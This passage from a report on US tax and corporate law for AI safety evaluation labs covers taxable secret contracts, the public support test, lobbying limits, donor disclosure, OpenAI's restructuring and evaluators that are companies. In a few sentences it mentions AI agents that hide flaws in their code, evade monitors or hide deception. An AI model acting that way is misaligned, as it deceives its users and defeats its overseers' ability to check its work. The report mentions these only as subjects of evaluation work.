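| 512(b)(8) | Colleges, universities and hospitals | Research for anybody |
| 512(b)(9) | Organisations that primarily do fundamental research with freely available results | Research for anybody |

The first exclusion would cover research for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but not for the UK's AI Security Institute or the European AI Office. Income from those two might be untaxed anyway if the work furthered the lab's purpose. Under the second exclusion, a university laboratory could do secret research for OpenAI without owing this tax, while an independent nonprofit might owe it on an identical contract.

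Most independent labs would have to rely on the third exclusion, and many of them may not qualify. Under a Baylor University tax policy (2022), fundamental research doesn't include research done primarily for commercial or industrial application. A lab that studies how neural networks represent ideas could make a good case that its work is fundamental, but an evaluator that mostly tests particular companies' models would find that harder. Under the regulation, whether research is basic or applied doesn't affect a lab's status as a scientific charity. This exclusion does depend on that difference, so a tax-exempt lab can still have taxable contracts.

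Labs also sell things that their research produces. In the policy's example, an organisation with an experimental dairy herd can sell the milk without creating unrelated income, because milk is what the herd ordinarily produces. Processing the milk further generally makes the income unrelated, unless the processing itself contributes importantly to the exempt purpose. By the same reasoning, an AI lab could probably sell a dataset left over from an experiment. Turning the dataset into a monitoring product with a sales team and customer support would be more like processing the milk further.

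### One contract under two sets of terms

Suppose an AI developer pays a lab $400,000 to find out whether an unreleased coding agent hides flaws in the software it writes. The lab invents a new experiment and controls the data. Staff and computing cost $300,000, leaving a $100,000 profit. The lab takes on contracts like this regularly.

In one version, the lab publishes the method and full results within about three months of finishing, after the developer has had time to apply for patents. In the other, the developer owns the results and keeps them secret so competitors can't learn from them.

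| Question | Published promptly | Kept secret by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it research or ordinary testing? | Probably research, because the method is new and the lab controls the study | Probably research, for the same reasons |
| Is it in the public interest? | Yes | No |
| Is the income related to the lab's purpose? | Yes | No |
| Does section 512 exclude the income? | The lab doesn't need an exclusion | Only if the lab primarily does fundamental research and makes its results freely available |
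| Federal tax if no exclusion applies | $0 | $20,790 |

The tax figure uses the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent and the $1,000 deduction that section 512 allows: ($100,000 − $1,000) × 0.21 = $20,790. If the lab had done only one such contract, it might owe nothing, because the tax applies only to businesses that an organisation regularly carries on.

The problem is that the lab agrees to secrecy for the developer's commercial benefit. The developer's ownership of the results is not a problem, because under the 1976 ruling it could own every patent even if the lab published the work. As worded, the last exclusion depends on what the lab primarily does, not on the terms of each job. A lab that did mostly fundamental, freely available research could therefore keep the results of this contract secret and still pay no tax on the income.

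Partial secrecy is harder to classify. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment raised no tax question, because METR had taken no payment. A safety lab that had charged for the same assessment would have to argue that the published version still contained substantially all the useful information, which would be difficult because the redactions removed most of its best evidence. If Anthropic feared that helping other developers would lose it its lead, that is the sort of business reason the IRS rejected. If it feared that helping them would speed up AI development dangerously, the safety lab could argue that the redactions protected the public. Both could be true, and the 1976 ruling doesn't cover that case.

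A lab with a $10 million budget can absorb a tax bill of $20,790, and one secret contract is very unlikely to make it lose its exemption. The risk grows with the share of its work that serves only paying clients. At 80 per cent, the lab would look like the medical organisation that the IRS refused to exempt in 2017. A lab with a few such contracts is probably safe, since the regulation lets a charity do some research outside its exempt purpose as long as that research isn't its primary purpose. But the same regulation allows only an insubstantial amount of activity outside the exempt purpose, so it isn't clear how much of this work a lab could do without risking its exemption. A lab that expects many secret contracts would be better off putting them in a separate taxable company.

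## How dependence on a few donors can cost a lab its public charity status

A lab whose research qualifies as scientific can still become a private foundation if most of its money comes from a few people. The public support test depends on how many donors the lab has and what kind they are, not on whether they work for an AI developer. A lab that refuses gifts from developers' employees, as METR does, can therefore do worse on the test than one that accepts them.

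### How the test works

Most labs that rely on donations would claim public charity status under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code. They show that they qualify on Schedule A, a form attached to the annual tax return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026), a lab adds up its support for the current tax year and the four years before it, and at least a third must come from governments, the general public and other public charities. A lab that falls short can still qualify with 10 per cent if other evidence shows that it is publicly supported.

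A private donor's gift counts in full towards the lab's total support, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 1.170A–9* (2014), it counts towards *public* support only up to 2 per cent of that total. The cap applies to individuals, companies and private foundations, but not to governments or most public charities.

A lab normally leaves fees for work that furthers its purpose out of both its public support and its total support. A government grant counts as support if it helps the lab serve the public, but a payment for advice the government wants for its own use is a fee. METR's income from the European AI Office for technical advice would probably be a fee. The lab also leaves out donated services and free use of equipment, so free access to a developer's models probably doesn't affect the result, however much it is worth.

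### A worked example

If a lab received $50 million over five years, each private donor can add at most $1 million, or 2 per cent of that total, to its public support.

| Source | Amount received | Counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $30m | $1m |
| A public charity | $8m | $8m |
| US government grants | $2m | $2m |
| Four AI developer employees, $2m each | $8m | $4m |
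| Many small donors | $2m | $2m |
| Total | $50m | $17m |

The fraction is 17/50, or 34 per cent, so the lab just passes. The fraction would fall below a third if the lab refused the employees' gifts, or if it kept them and the foundation doubled its giving.

| | Total support | Cap per donor | Public support | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $50m | $1m | $17m | 34% |
| Lab refuses the employees' gifts | $42m | $0.84m | $12.84m | 30.6% |
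| Lab keeps them and the foundation gives $60m | $80m | $1.6m | $20m | 25% |

A short formula shows why. If *T* is total support, *U* is the support that counts in full and *n* is the number of private donors who have reached the cap, the fraction is

*U* / *T* + 0.02*n*.

Every donor above the cap adds exactly two percentage points to the lab's public support, whether they gave $2 million or $30 million. In the example, *U* is $12 million and *n* is 5, which gives 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34. If the foundation doubles its gift, it still adds only two points, but *U* / *T* drops from 24 per cent to 15 per cent because the total has grown. The foundation could add only about $1.4 million before public support fell below a third. A lab funded entirely by large private donors would need 17 of them to reach a third.

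A ban on employee donations makes it only a little harder for a lab to keep its public charity status. After refusing the $8 million, the lab could get its public support back to a third by raising about $1.7 million more from small donors, governments or public charities, though it would still have lost most of the income.

The IRS counts a donor, their spouse and certain other relatives as one person, along with any company in which they own a large enough share. If two of the four employees were married to each other, the lab would lose two percentage points and fail the test with 32 per cent. The tax code doesn't group siblings or colleagues in this way. Four Anthropic engineers therefore count as four separate members of the public, even though they have the same employer and their wealth depends on the same share price. The test doesn't measure whether a lab's donors have different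 interests.

### Qualifying with 10 per cent

A lab whose public support is below a third but at least 10 per cent can still qualify as a public charity under the *facts and circumstances* test. It must have a genuine, continuing programme for raising money from the public, governments or other public charities, though this need not be a mass appeal if one would not suit its work. The IRS then considers the rest of the evidence, which must be stronger the closer the lab is to 10 per cent.

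Several of the factors in the regulation suit research labs. A lab has a stronger case if it regularly publishes studies that universities or the public widely use. A board of experts or community leaders also helps, provided they represent the public's interests and not those of a few donors. Getting a significant part of the budget from a government agency or public charity helps too, if that funder holds the lab accountable for the money.

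The regulation's examples illustrate the standard. An orchestra received $400,000 of its $520,000 in contributions from two people, which left it with only 27 per cent public support. It qualified because it had a varied board, gave public concerts and was trying to raise more money. A grantmaking trust with 17 per cent public support did not qualify. Its founder and two relatives were the only trustees, and it raised money from the public through an annual charity ball at his house. A public garden with 5 per cent public support failed automatically, although it was free, popular and run by people unrelated to its benefactor.

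Judging by these examples, the lab in the table would probably keep its status at 30.6 per cent or even 25 per cent if it had an independent board and made a real effort to find new donors. After refusing the employees, it would fall below 10 per cent only if the foundation gave more than $138 million. Below a third, however, the lab can't be certain of keeping its status, because the decision depends on the IRS's judgment as well as on arithmetic. It must also explain each year why it qualifies, in a part of Schedule A that anyone, including its critics, can read.

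### New labs, bad years and unexpected gifts

A new lab doesn't have to pass the test for its first five tax years. It only has to show that it can reasonably expect to attract broad support, and the regulation allows a young organisation to start with a few people likely to provide seed money. In its sixth year, the lab can use either its first five years or the most recent five. The IRS advises new charities to do the calculation privately every year. This is sensible because a founder who first checks in year six will find it hard to change five years of fundraising.

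Established labs also get some warning. A lab that reaches a third in one year automatically qualifies for the next. It becomes a private foundation only after failing both versions of the test two years in a row.

A single very large gift can still threaten a lab's status, because it stays in the calculation for five years. But a lab can exclude an *unusual grant* from both public and total support. The grant has to come from a disinterested donor who was attracted by the lab's public support, and its size has to be unexpected and large enough to threaten the lab's status. A $20 million gift from an Anthropic co-founder with no previous connection to the lab in the example would lower the fraction from 34 to about 29 per cent if it counted, but leave it unchanged if it was an unusual grant. The foundation that had already given $30 million would find it much harder to describe another $30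 million as unexpected. A lab that isn't sure whether a grant qualifies can ask the IRS for a decision before accepting the money.

Donors can normally rely on an IRS letter confirming that a lab is a public charity, but not if they were responsible for its loss of that status. An outside donor, but not the lab's founders or managers, can get protection by asking for a written statement that the gift won't have this effect. One of the lab's officers must sign the statement, and five years of financial data must support it. A foundation that plans to double its support for a small lab should ask for one.

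### Gifts that arrive through another charity

A grant from a public charity counts in full unless a donor "expressly or impliedly earmarked" the money for the lab. If one person had given $8 million to the public charity in the example on the understanding that the money would go to the lab, the IRS would treat that person as the donor. Only $1 million of it would count, and the fraction would fall to 20 per cent.

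Pooled funds usually avoid this problem because their managers choose the recipients. Donor-advised funds are more controversial because the donor picks the recipient and the charity that holds the account nearly always agrees. The gift still generally counts as coming from the charity. According to the legal commentary *Ninth Circuit Affirms Parks Case*, this depends on whether the fund has independent discretion and control over the money or is "a mere conduit".

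The law firm Adler & Colvin (2017) gives the example of a charity with a single donor, which is a private foundation if the donor gives to it directly but a public charity if the donor recommends the same grants from a donor-advised fund. In the worked example, the lab's fraction would rise from 34 to 42 per cent if the four employees gave through donor-advised funds, although nobody's influence over the lab would change.

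A lab that, like Epoch AI, got about $48 million of its $50 million in gifts from one funder would be even more sensitive to the type of funder. If the gifts arrived within five years and the funder was a private foundation, the lab could have at most 6 per cent public support and would fail even the 10 per cent version of the test. If the money came from a donor-advised fund with real discretion, the lab would have at least 96 per cent public support.

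In Notice 2017-73, the Treasury and the IRS said they were considering closing this gap with new rules to stop people from using donor-advised funds to get around the taxes on private foundations. According to the National Law Review, the rules would have treated the person who put money into the fund as the donor, so the 2 per cent cap would have applied. Mondaq reports that a grant from the charity that runs the fund would still have counted in full if the charity confirmed that no donor had advised on it.

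The notice also proposed counting all anonymous gifts as if they came from one person. If the four employees in the example gave anonymously through donor-advised funds, the lab's fraction would be 42 per cent under current rules but 28 per cent under the proposal. Staff at AI developers might want to give this way if they fear retaliation.

The Treasury kept the project on its list of planned guidance until 2024–25 and then dropped it. According to EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025), it is unclear whether the work will continue. The Treasury said the projects it left out did not belong to its priority categories (KPMG, 2025). It is still considering other rules on donor-advised funds, but these concern penalty taxes on certain payments out of the funds (Council on Foundations, *Proposed Rule*). The notice never changed the calculation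 by itself, so gifts from donor-advised funds appear to count in full for now. A lab that passes only because of these gifts should probably calculate its fraction without them.

### Why charging for evaluations doesn't solve the problem

An evaluator funded by fees from AI developers would rely little on donors, but it would probably have trouble staying a public charity. A charity fails the public support test in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) if almost all its support comes from fees for its services and it gets very little from governments or the public. In the regulation's example, an organisation earned $500,000 from a research contract with the Department of Transportation and raised only $5,000 in contributions. It failed the test even though its client was the federal government.

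Section 509(a)(2) sets another test, which does count fees. More than a third of a charity's support must come from gifts, grants, membership fees and payments for work related to its purpose, and no more than a third from investments and unrelated business. In any year, though, payments from one customer count only up to $5,000 or 1 per cent of the charity's support, whichever is greater. The test therefore suits museums and theatres, which sell tickets to thousands of people. A large evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least 34 clients, and fewer companies than that are building frontier models.

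It is also stricter about large donors, because it doesn't count any money from "disqualified persons". These include anyone who has given more than $5,000 if that is over 2 per cent of all the contributions the charity has ever received. The lab in the worked example would probably have to leave out the money from the foundation and all four employees, which would reduce its fraction to 12/50, or 24 per cent.

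### What the lab would lose

A lab that becomes a private foundation still pays no income tax on donations, but in the second failed year it starts paying a 1.39 per cent tax on its net investment income. This tax is trivial for a lab that spends most of what it raises. METR, for example, would owe about $500 on the $36,120 of investment income it reported for 2024. The lab also has to file a different return, Form 990-PF, which has a box for former public charities to tick (IRS, *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, 2026).

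A public charity can keep its donors' names out of the published version of its tax return, but a private foundation has to disclose who gave it $5,000 or more, and how much. METR names its supporters without amounts, and Transluce publishes percentages without names. If either became a private foundation, the public would see both names and amounts for those donors. This would help readers of its evaluations, but donors who had counted on anonymity would probably leave.

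The other restrictions begin the year after. The most awkward is the ban on *self-dealing*, which covers most transactions between a foundation and its substantial donors, even at a fair price. If OpenAI had made a large enough donation to such a lab, the lab could use OpenAI's models for free in its charitable work but could not pay for them, even at half price. If the lab did pay, OpenAI would owe a penalty tax. A lab that wanted to pay for its tokens to avoid depending on a developer's generosity would first have to make sure the developer wasn't a major donor.

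Private foundations must also spend about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year on charitable purposes, which a busy lab would do anyway. A bigger problem is that other foundations would find the lab harder to fund. They would have to exercise *expenditure responsibility*, which means investigating the lab beforehand, getting a written agreement, collecting reports on how it spends the money and reporting the grant to the IRS. Large foundations do this routinely, but a small one may prefer to support a public charity. According to EY, the Treasury plans to propose new regulations on expenditure responsibility, although its plan does not specify what they will cover.

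### What donors of shares would lose

Tax deductions are less generous for gifts to an ordinary private foundation than for gifts to a public charity. A donor who gives a public charity shares they have held for more than a year can deduct the full market value, up to 30 per cent of their income for the year. For a private foundation the limit is 20 per cent, and the deduction for shares that aren't traded on a stock market generally covers only what the donor originally paid, which may be almost nothing for an early employee of the company.

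Since the start of 2026, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law Congress passed in 2025, has also limited how much donors can save in tax by giving. They can't deduct gifts worth less than 0.5 per cent of their income, and those in the top tax bracket save at most 35 cents for each dollar they deduct, down from 37.

Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million in 2026 gives shares worth $1 million that cost her $50,000 several years ago. She makes no other gifts. The 0.5 per cent rule reduces her deduction by $25,000 in every case.

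| Gift | Deduction | Federal income tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| Listed or unlisted shares to a public charity | $975,000 | $341,250 |
| Listed shares to an ordinary private foundation | $975,000 | $341,250 |
| Unlisted shares to an ordinary private foundation | $25,000 | $8,750 |

She avoids capital gains tax on the shares whichever recipient she chooses. But if her employer isn't listed on a stock market, she loses more than $330,000 in tax savings by giving to the private foundation. Most of this disadvantage disappears if the company is listed, though shares that staff can't yet sell may not count as listed for this purpose.

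A research lab that becomes a private foundation has a good chance of preserving its donors' full tax deductions. If it spends enough of its money directly on its own charitable work, it can qualify as a *private operating foundation*, whose donors get the same deductions as donors to a public charity. A lab that runs its own experiments should generally meet that requirement, while an organisation that mostly passes money on to other researchers would not. The lab would still have to follow the self-dealing rules and publish its donors' names.

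### METR's tax return

METR's 2024 tax return shows how little outsiders can learn about a young evaluator's public support. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the return, lists revenue of $13,639,155, 99.7 per cent of it from contributions. METR's year-end net assets and its surplus for the year were both $5,404,631, so it seems to have started 2024 with no net assets. This suggests that 2024 was its first year as a separate charity.

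If so, METR's Schedule A for 2024 should contain no public support percentage, because a charity in its first five years ticks a box and skips the calculation. The first percentage would appear in the return for 2029. METR could publish a running figure before then, since the IRS advises new charities to calculate one.

Based on 2024's revenue alone, at most about $273,000 from any one private donor would count as public support. Money from METR's pooled funds and public charity supporters would count in full, so METR probably passes the public support test comfortably, though this can't be confirmed from a list of names without amounts. The $10 million that METR received through RAND is harder to classify. It might count in full if RAND is a publicly supported charity and chose METR independently. If Gyges's unproven suspicion about the grant were right, the IRS could treat the money as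 earmarked and attribute it to the original donor.

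## What charitable status restricts and what it protects

In return for tax advantages, a public charity accepts limits on its political activity and pay, and it publishes annual accounts. It also has no owners, which is the best reason for an evaluator to choose this legal form.

### Elections and lobbying

A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains. A charity that does so can lose its exemption and owe a penalty tax on the money it spent. A charity's staff can still campaign on their own time and in their own names.

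The ban keeps charities out of elections in which AI has become an issue. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a project by Public First Action to support lawmakers who had backed AI safeguards. A charity could not have spent any money on it. Less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that AI safety PACs (political action committees, which raise money for campaigns) had become a major source of election funding.

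Enforcement of the ban on supporting candidates is patchy. A 2025 New York Times investigation identified at least 53 charities that had endorsed candidates or raised money for them, according to *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Patchy enforcement still leaves a controversial lab at risk, because officials who dislike its work can choose to enforce the rule against it.

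Charities may lobby, but by default lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what they do. The IRS decides this from all the circumstances, including volunteers' hours, so a charity can't be sure where the limit is. Most public charities can avoid this uncertainty by filing a one-page form to choose the *expenditure test* in section 501(h), which limits only what they spend on lobbying.

The test sets a ceiling based on *E*, which is roughly what the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year. The ceiling is 20 per cent of the first $500,000, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives an overall maximum of $1 million. For a charity that spends more than $1.5 million, the ceiling is therefore

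$225,000 + 0.05 × (*E* − $1,500,000), up to $1,000,000.

For a lab that spends $10 million, the ceiling is $225,000 + $425,000 = $650,000. The lab may spend no more than a quarter of that on *grassroots* lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a bill.

| Annual spending | Lobbying ceiling | Share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
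| $1.5m | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $10m | $650,000 | 6.5% | $162,500 |
| $17m | $1,000,000 | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50m | $1,000,000 | 2% | $250,000 |

If the $10 million lab spent $750,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax (Political Law Briefing, 2026) on the $100,000 above its $650,000 ceiling. It would risk its exemption only if its lobbying normally exceeded 150 per cent of the ceiling, averaged over four years. Few technical labs will want to spend close to $650,000 on lobbying, so the limit matters much more to advocacy groups, whose main purpose is often to change the law.

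The definition of lobbying is also fairly narrow. Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation. A researcher who tells a senator that AI agents can evade their monitors isn't lobbying unless she also takes a position on a bill. A lab that comments on a regulator's draft rules isn't lobbying either, because regulators are not legislators.

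Treasury regulations exempt nonpartisan analysis, study or research from the limits on lobbying, even if it supports or opposes a bill. The analysis has to present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, and the charity can't send it only to people on one side or use it to directly urge readers to act. For example, an evaluator could publish a study of how developers report accidents and conclude that a pending bill would improve reporting. If the study included a button for emailing senators, it would lose the exemption.

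Another exception covers technical advice that a legislative committee or other government body requests in writing. A request from a single legislator isn't enough, and the answer must be available to every member of that body. Apollo Research (2026) reports that its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified before the US Senate in September about AI systems that hide deception. Apollo is a company and has no such limit on its lobbying. A charity's director could have given the same testimony without using any of the charity's lobbying allowance if the committee had requested it in writing.

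A private foundation has no lobbying allowance and owes a tax on any money it spends on lobbying, according to FindLaw. A lab that failed the public support test would therefore lose its whole $650,000 allowance, though it could still publish nonpartisan analysis and answer committees' requests.

### Adding a political arm

Some charities set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" groups. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), these groups can lobby without limit and take part in election campaigns, as long as campaigning and other non-exempt work are not their primary activity. They pay no income tax on donations, but donors generally can't deduct their gifts.

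Donors who want to change AI policy have a good reason to favour a 501(c)(4). Foundations and donor-advised funds can support charities much more easily than 501(c)(4)s, so money that a group can spend freely on lobbying is scarcer. An individual who has no use for a tax deduction loses nothing by giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity.

For other donors, the lost deduction sets a price. Somebody who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity can give a charity $1.54 for the same after-tax cost as $1 to a 501(c)(4), because 1 / (1 − 0.35) = 1.54. She should choose the 501(c)(4) if she thinks each dollar does at least 54 per cent more good there. A donor who gives away a large part of a fortune in one year may reach the limit on deductions, and beyond that limit the two gifts could cost the same. (She can usually carry unused deductions forward for five years, so they may still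 be worth something.)

A 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections owes tax on that spending or on its net investment income, whichever is smaller. It could therefore owe a considerable amount if it sells donated Anthropic shares at a large gain and spends the proceeds on a Senate race.

The charity can't freely pass tax-deductible donations to the political arm. The two need separate accounts, and the arm has to pay its share of the cost of joint staff and offices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an unrestricted grant to a non-charity that lobbies, such as the political arm, can count towards the charity's own lobbying limit.

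The argument for a 501(c)(4) is much weaker for an evaluator, because its reports have to persuade legislators of both parties. If its sister organisation has just spent $1 million trying to unseat a senator, the senator's colleagues will have an easy excuse to ignore the evaluator's next report. Critics already look for such ties. Crozier (2026) puts "independent" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* because of who backs the groups. Donors who want both evaluation and campaigning should probably fund them at unrelated organisations.

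### Pay

The ban on *private inurement* stops a charity's earnings from going to insiders, who are people with substantial influence over it, such as directors, senior managers, founders and sometimes large donors. Insiders can still receive a salary, even a high one, if it is reasonable for the work.

An insider who receives too much owes an *excess benefit tax*. Suppose a lab pays its director $700,000 for work worth $500,000. She has to return the extra $200,000 with interest and pay a 25 per cent tax on it ($50,000). If she doesn't return the money in time, she owes another 200 per cent ($400,000). Board members who knowingly approved the salary can owe $20,000 between them, and in a particularly bad case the IRS may also revoke the lab's exemption.

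A board can protect itself by following a set procedure for approving pay. Members with no personal interest in the decision approve the amount in advance, using evidence of what similar organisations pay for similar jobs, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS then has to show that the pay was unreasonable.

The evidence may include pay at for-profit companies, which helps an evaluator that competes with AI developers for staff. Its board could look at what OpenAI pays for the same research. But OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year is a poor guide, because OpenAI is very different from a nonprofit that raises $14 million a year. A written offer to the candidate from a comparable employer would be more convincing.

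A charity also pays a 21 per cent tax on the part of any salary above $1 million. The tax used to apply mainly to a charity's five highest-paid people, but since 2026 it can apply to any employee. Paying a researcher $1.5 million would cost the charity another $105,000 in tax. METR's advertised base salaries stop at $450,000, well below the threshold.

### What the public can see

Most charities of any size file *Form 990*, an annual return that anyone can read. It shows income, spending, grants, lobbying costs, the pay of directors and the best-paid staff, and whether the organisation has a written conflict of interest policy. The IRS has proposed adding leaders' convictions for fraud or terrorism to the form, according to CBS News' *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*.

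The law lets public charities keep large donors' names out of the public version mainly because donors may fear retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members had lost jobs and faced violence after their names became public. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give their donor lists to the state's attorney general every year.

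A 501(c)(4) can keep even more information secret, since it no longer has to give the IRS its donors' names. At a February 2026 congressional hearing, one speaker complained that Form 990 doesn't require a 501(c)(4) to disclose foreign funding, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Six Key Moments* (2026).

Rules that keep donors' names private protect an engineer who gives to a group her employer dislikes. They also mean that readers of an evaluation can learn who paid for it only from the evaluator's own disclosures, not from Form 990.

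### OpenAI's subpoenas

Donors' names can come out in a lawsuit even if they are kept off a tax return. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, during litigation with Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI asked Encode and another critic, the Midas Project, about their contacts and funders, especially Musk. OpenAI also asked for private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Encode had worked on the bill and criticised OpenAI's plans to restructure.

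Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He said using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, also described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest.

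Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his statement, which says that Musk doesn't fund Encode and has never spoken to its staff. Calvin accepts that a demand limited to Encode's funders and its dealings with Musk might have been in good faith, but his main objection is that OpenAI went further.

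Calvin is right to distinguish questions about Musk's funding from demands for private messages. Musk owned a rival AI developer, and evaluators themselves promise to disclose a rival's money as a conflict of interest, so OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether its critics took his money. But a company that demands every private message about a bill learns much more about its critics' plans than about their funding.

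A subpoena can harm a recipient that has nothing to hide. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about its subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making a group uninsurable is another way to limit its speech. The San Francisco Foundation also said it had received a subpoena after leading a petition to California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

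A charity can promise donors that it won't publish their names and that it will resist excessive demands for them in court, but it can't honestly promise complete anonymity. A group that already names its main funders publicly has less to fear from questions about its funding, though it could still have to pay legal fees.

### What happens to a charity's assets

Nobody holds shares in a charity. Its directors can't pay themselves a dividend or keep the proceeds of a sale, because the money has to be used for charitable purposes. Donors usually can't sue to enforce this. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcement, and they can take directors to court for misusing charitable assets.

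OpenAI's history is the biggest test of these protections. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with a mission to build artificial general intelligence safely for humanity's benefit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to free the business from the nonprofit's control.

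OpenAI gave up that plan in May 2025. Fast Company's *OpenAI transitions to a public benefit company* (2025) reports that its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the nonprofit would keep control, a decision made after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business would become a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) reports that the business would also remove its cap on profits.

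By September OpenAI was promising the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) put the nonprofit's initial stake at roughly $130 billion. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring only in return for several concessions, including control by a nonprofit foundation, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. Investors had been pressing for the restructuring, and SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment depend on it.

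The protection worked to the extent that investors couldn't simply take the business. Whether the nonprofit got a fair price is harder to say, because it exchanged one kind of claim for another. In simplified form, suppose that investors and staff could have taken at most *C* under the old caps and that the business eventually earns *V*. The nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. With a stake of 26 per cent, it receives 0.26*V*. The old arrangement is better for the nonprofit when

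*V* > *C* / 0.74.

If the caps had totaled $1 trillion (an invented figure), the old arrangement would be better for the nonprofit once OpenAI earned more than about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would now get $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. If it earned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $260 billion instead of nothing. The new deal is safer for the nonprofit, but it gives up most of the profits from the extreme success OpenAI's founders designed the cap for.

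The nonprofit's control of the company is also weaker than it sounds. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, so those members are largely supervising themselves. Despite its name, the foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to spend a minimum amount each year.

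Charity law let the attorneys general bargain on the public's behalf, which nobody could have done if OpenAI had always been an ordinary company. But OpenAI was one of the most valuable businesses in the world, and a small evaluator that changed its legal form would probably get far less attention.

### Evaluators that are companies

Apollo Research made such a change in January 2026, when it left its fiscal sponsor and became a PBC. It expected demand for its evaluations to grow and thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also wanted to sell tools that monitor AI agents. An outside firm valued the intellectual property that Apollo wanted to take, and the new company paid the nonprofit that amount.

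This follows the same principle as OpenAI's restructuring, that a charity can part with an asset if it gets fair value. But besides intellectual property, donors paid for an evaluator's reputation and its working relationships with developers, which may matter more and are hard to price.

Apollo raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board will add a second if it grows to six seats. Mission directors can object and warn the public, but with one vote in three, or two in six, they can't block a decision that all the other directors support.

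Luthien, another AI safety group that is becoming a PBC, has written a similar seat into its charter but has postponed filling it indefinitely. Its founders' shares carry seven times the usual votes, which lets the founders protect the mission for as long as they want to. Goodfire is also a company with outside investors.

| | 501(c)(3) public charity | 501(c)(4) | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
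| Can owners take profits? | No owners | No owners | Yes |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Election campaigns | Banned | Allowed if not the primary activity | Allowed within election law |
| Tax-deductible gifts | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Public accounts | Form 990 | Form 990 | Usually none if the company is unlisted |
| Who can enforce the purpose? | Mainly the IRS and state attorneys general | Mainly the IRS and state attorneys general | Mainly shareholders |

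A company can pay its staff in shares and raise money without asking a grantmaker, but its shareholders will want a return. Apollo plans to sell its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include developers whose models it evaluates. If so, it would have a commercial reason not to annoy them. Such sales could also conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies.

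A charity has no shareholders, but it can depend just as heavily on a donor. Coefficient Giving can't take a dividend from Epoch AI, but as Epoch's main donor it could influence what Epoch studies. Charity law lets a donor restrict a gift to any project within the charity's purposes. An evaluator with fifty customers might find it easier to refuse one of them than a charity would to refuse its only large donor.

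Even so, having no owners is an advantage. If a developer offered to buy Goodfire for a billion dollars, its investors would have a strong reason to sell. METR has no owners, and its directors could not keep any of the money from such an offer.

### Threats to tax exemptions

A charity also risks having the federal government revoke its tax exemption. In spring 2025 President Trump suggested that Harvard should lose its exemption, and that September he told the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt group was financing political violence. In August 2026 the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the exemptions of several left-leaning groups and aimed to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. A letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) asked the Treasury to explain.

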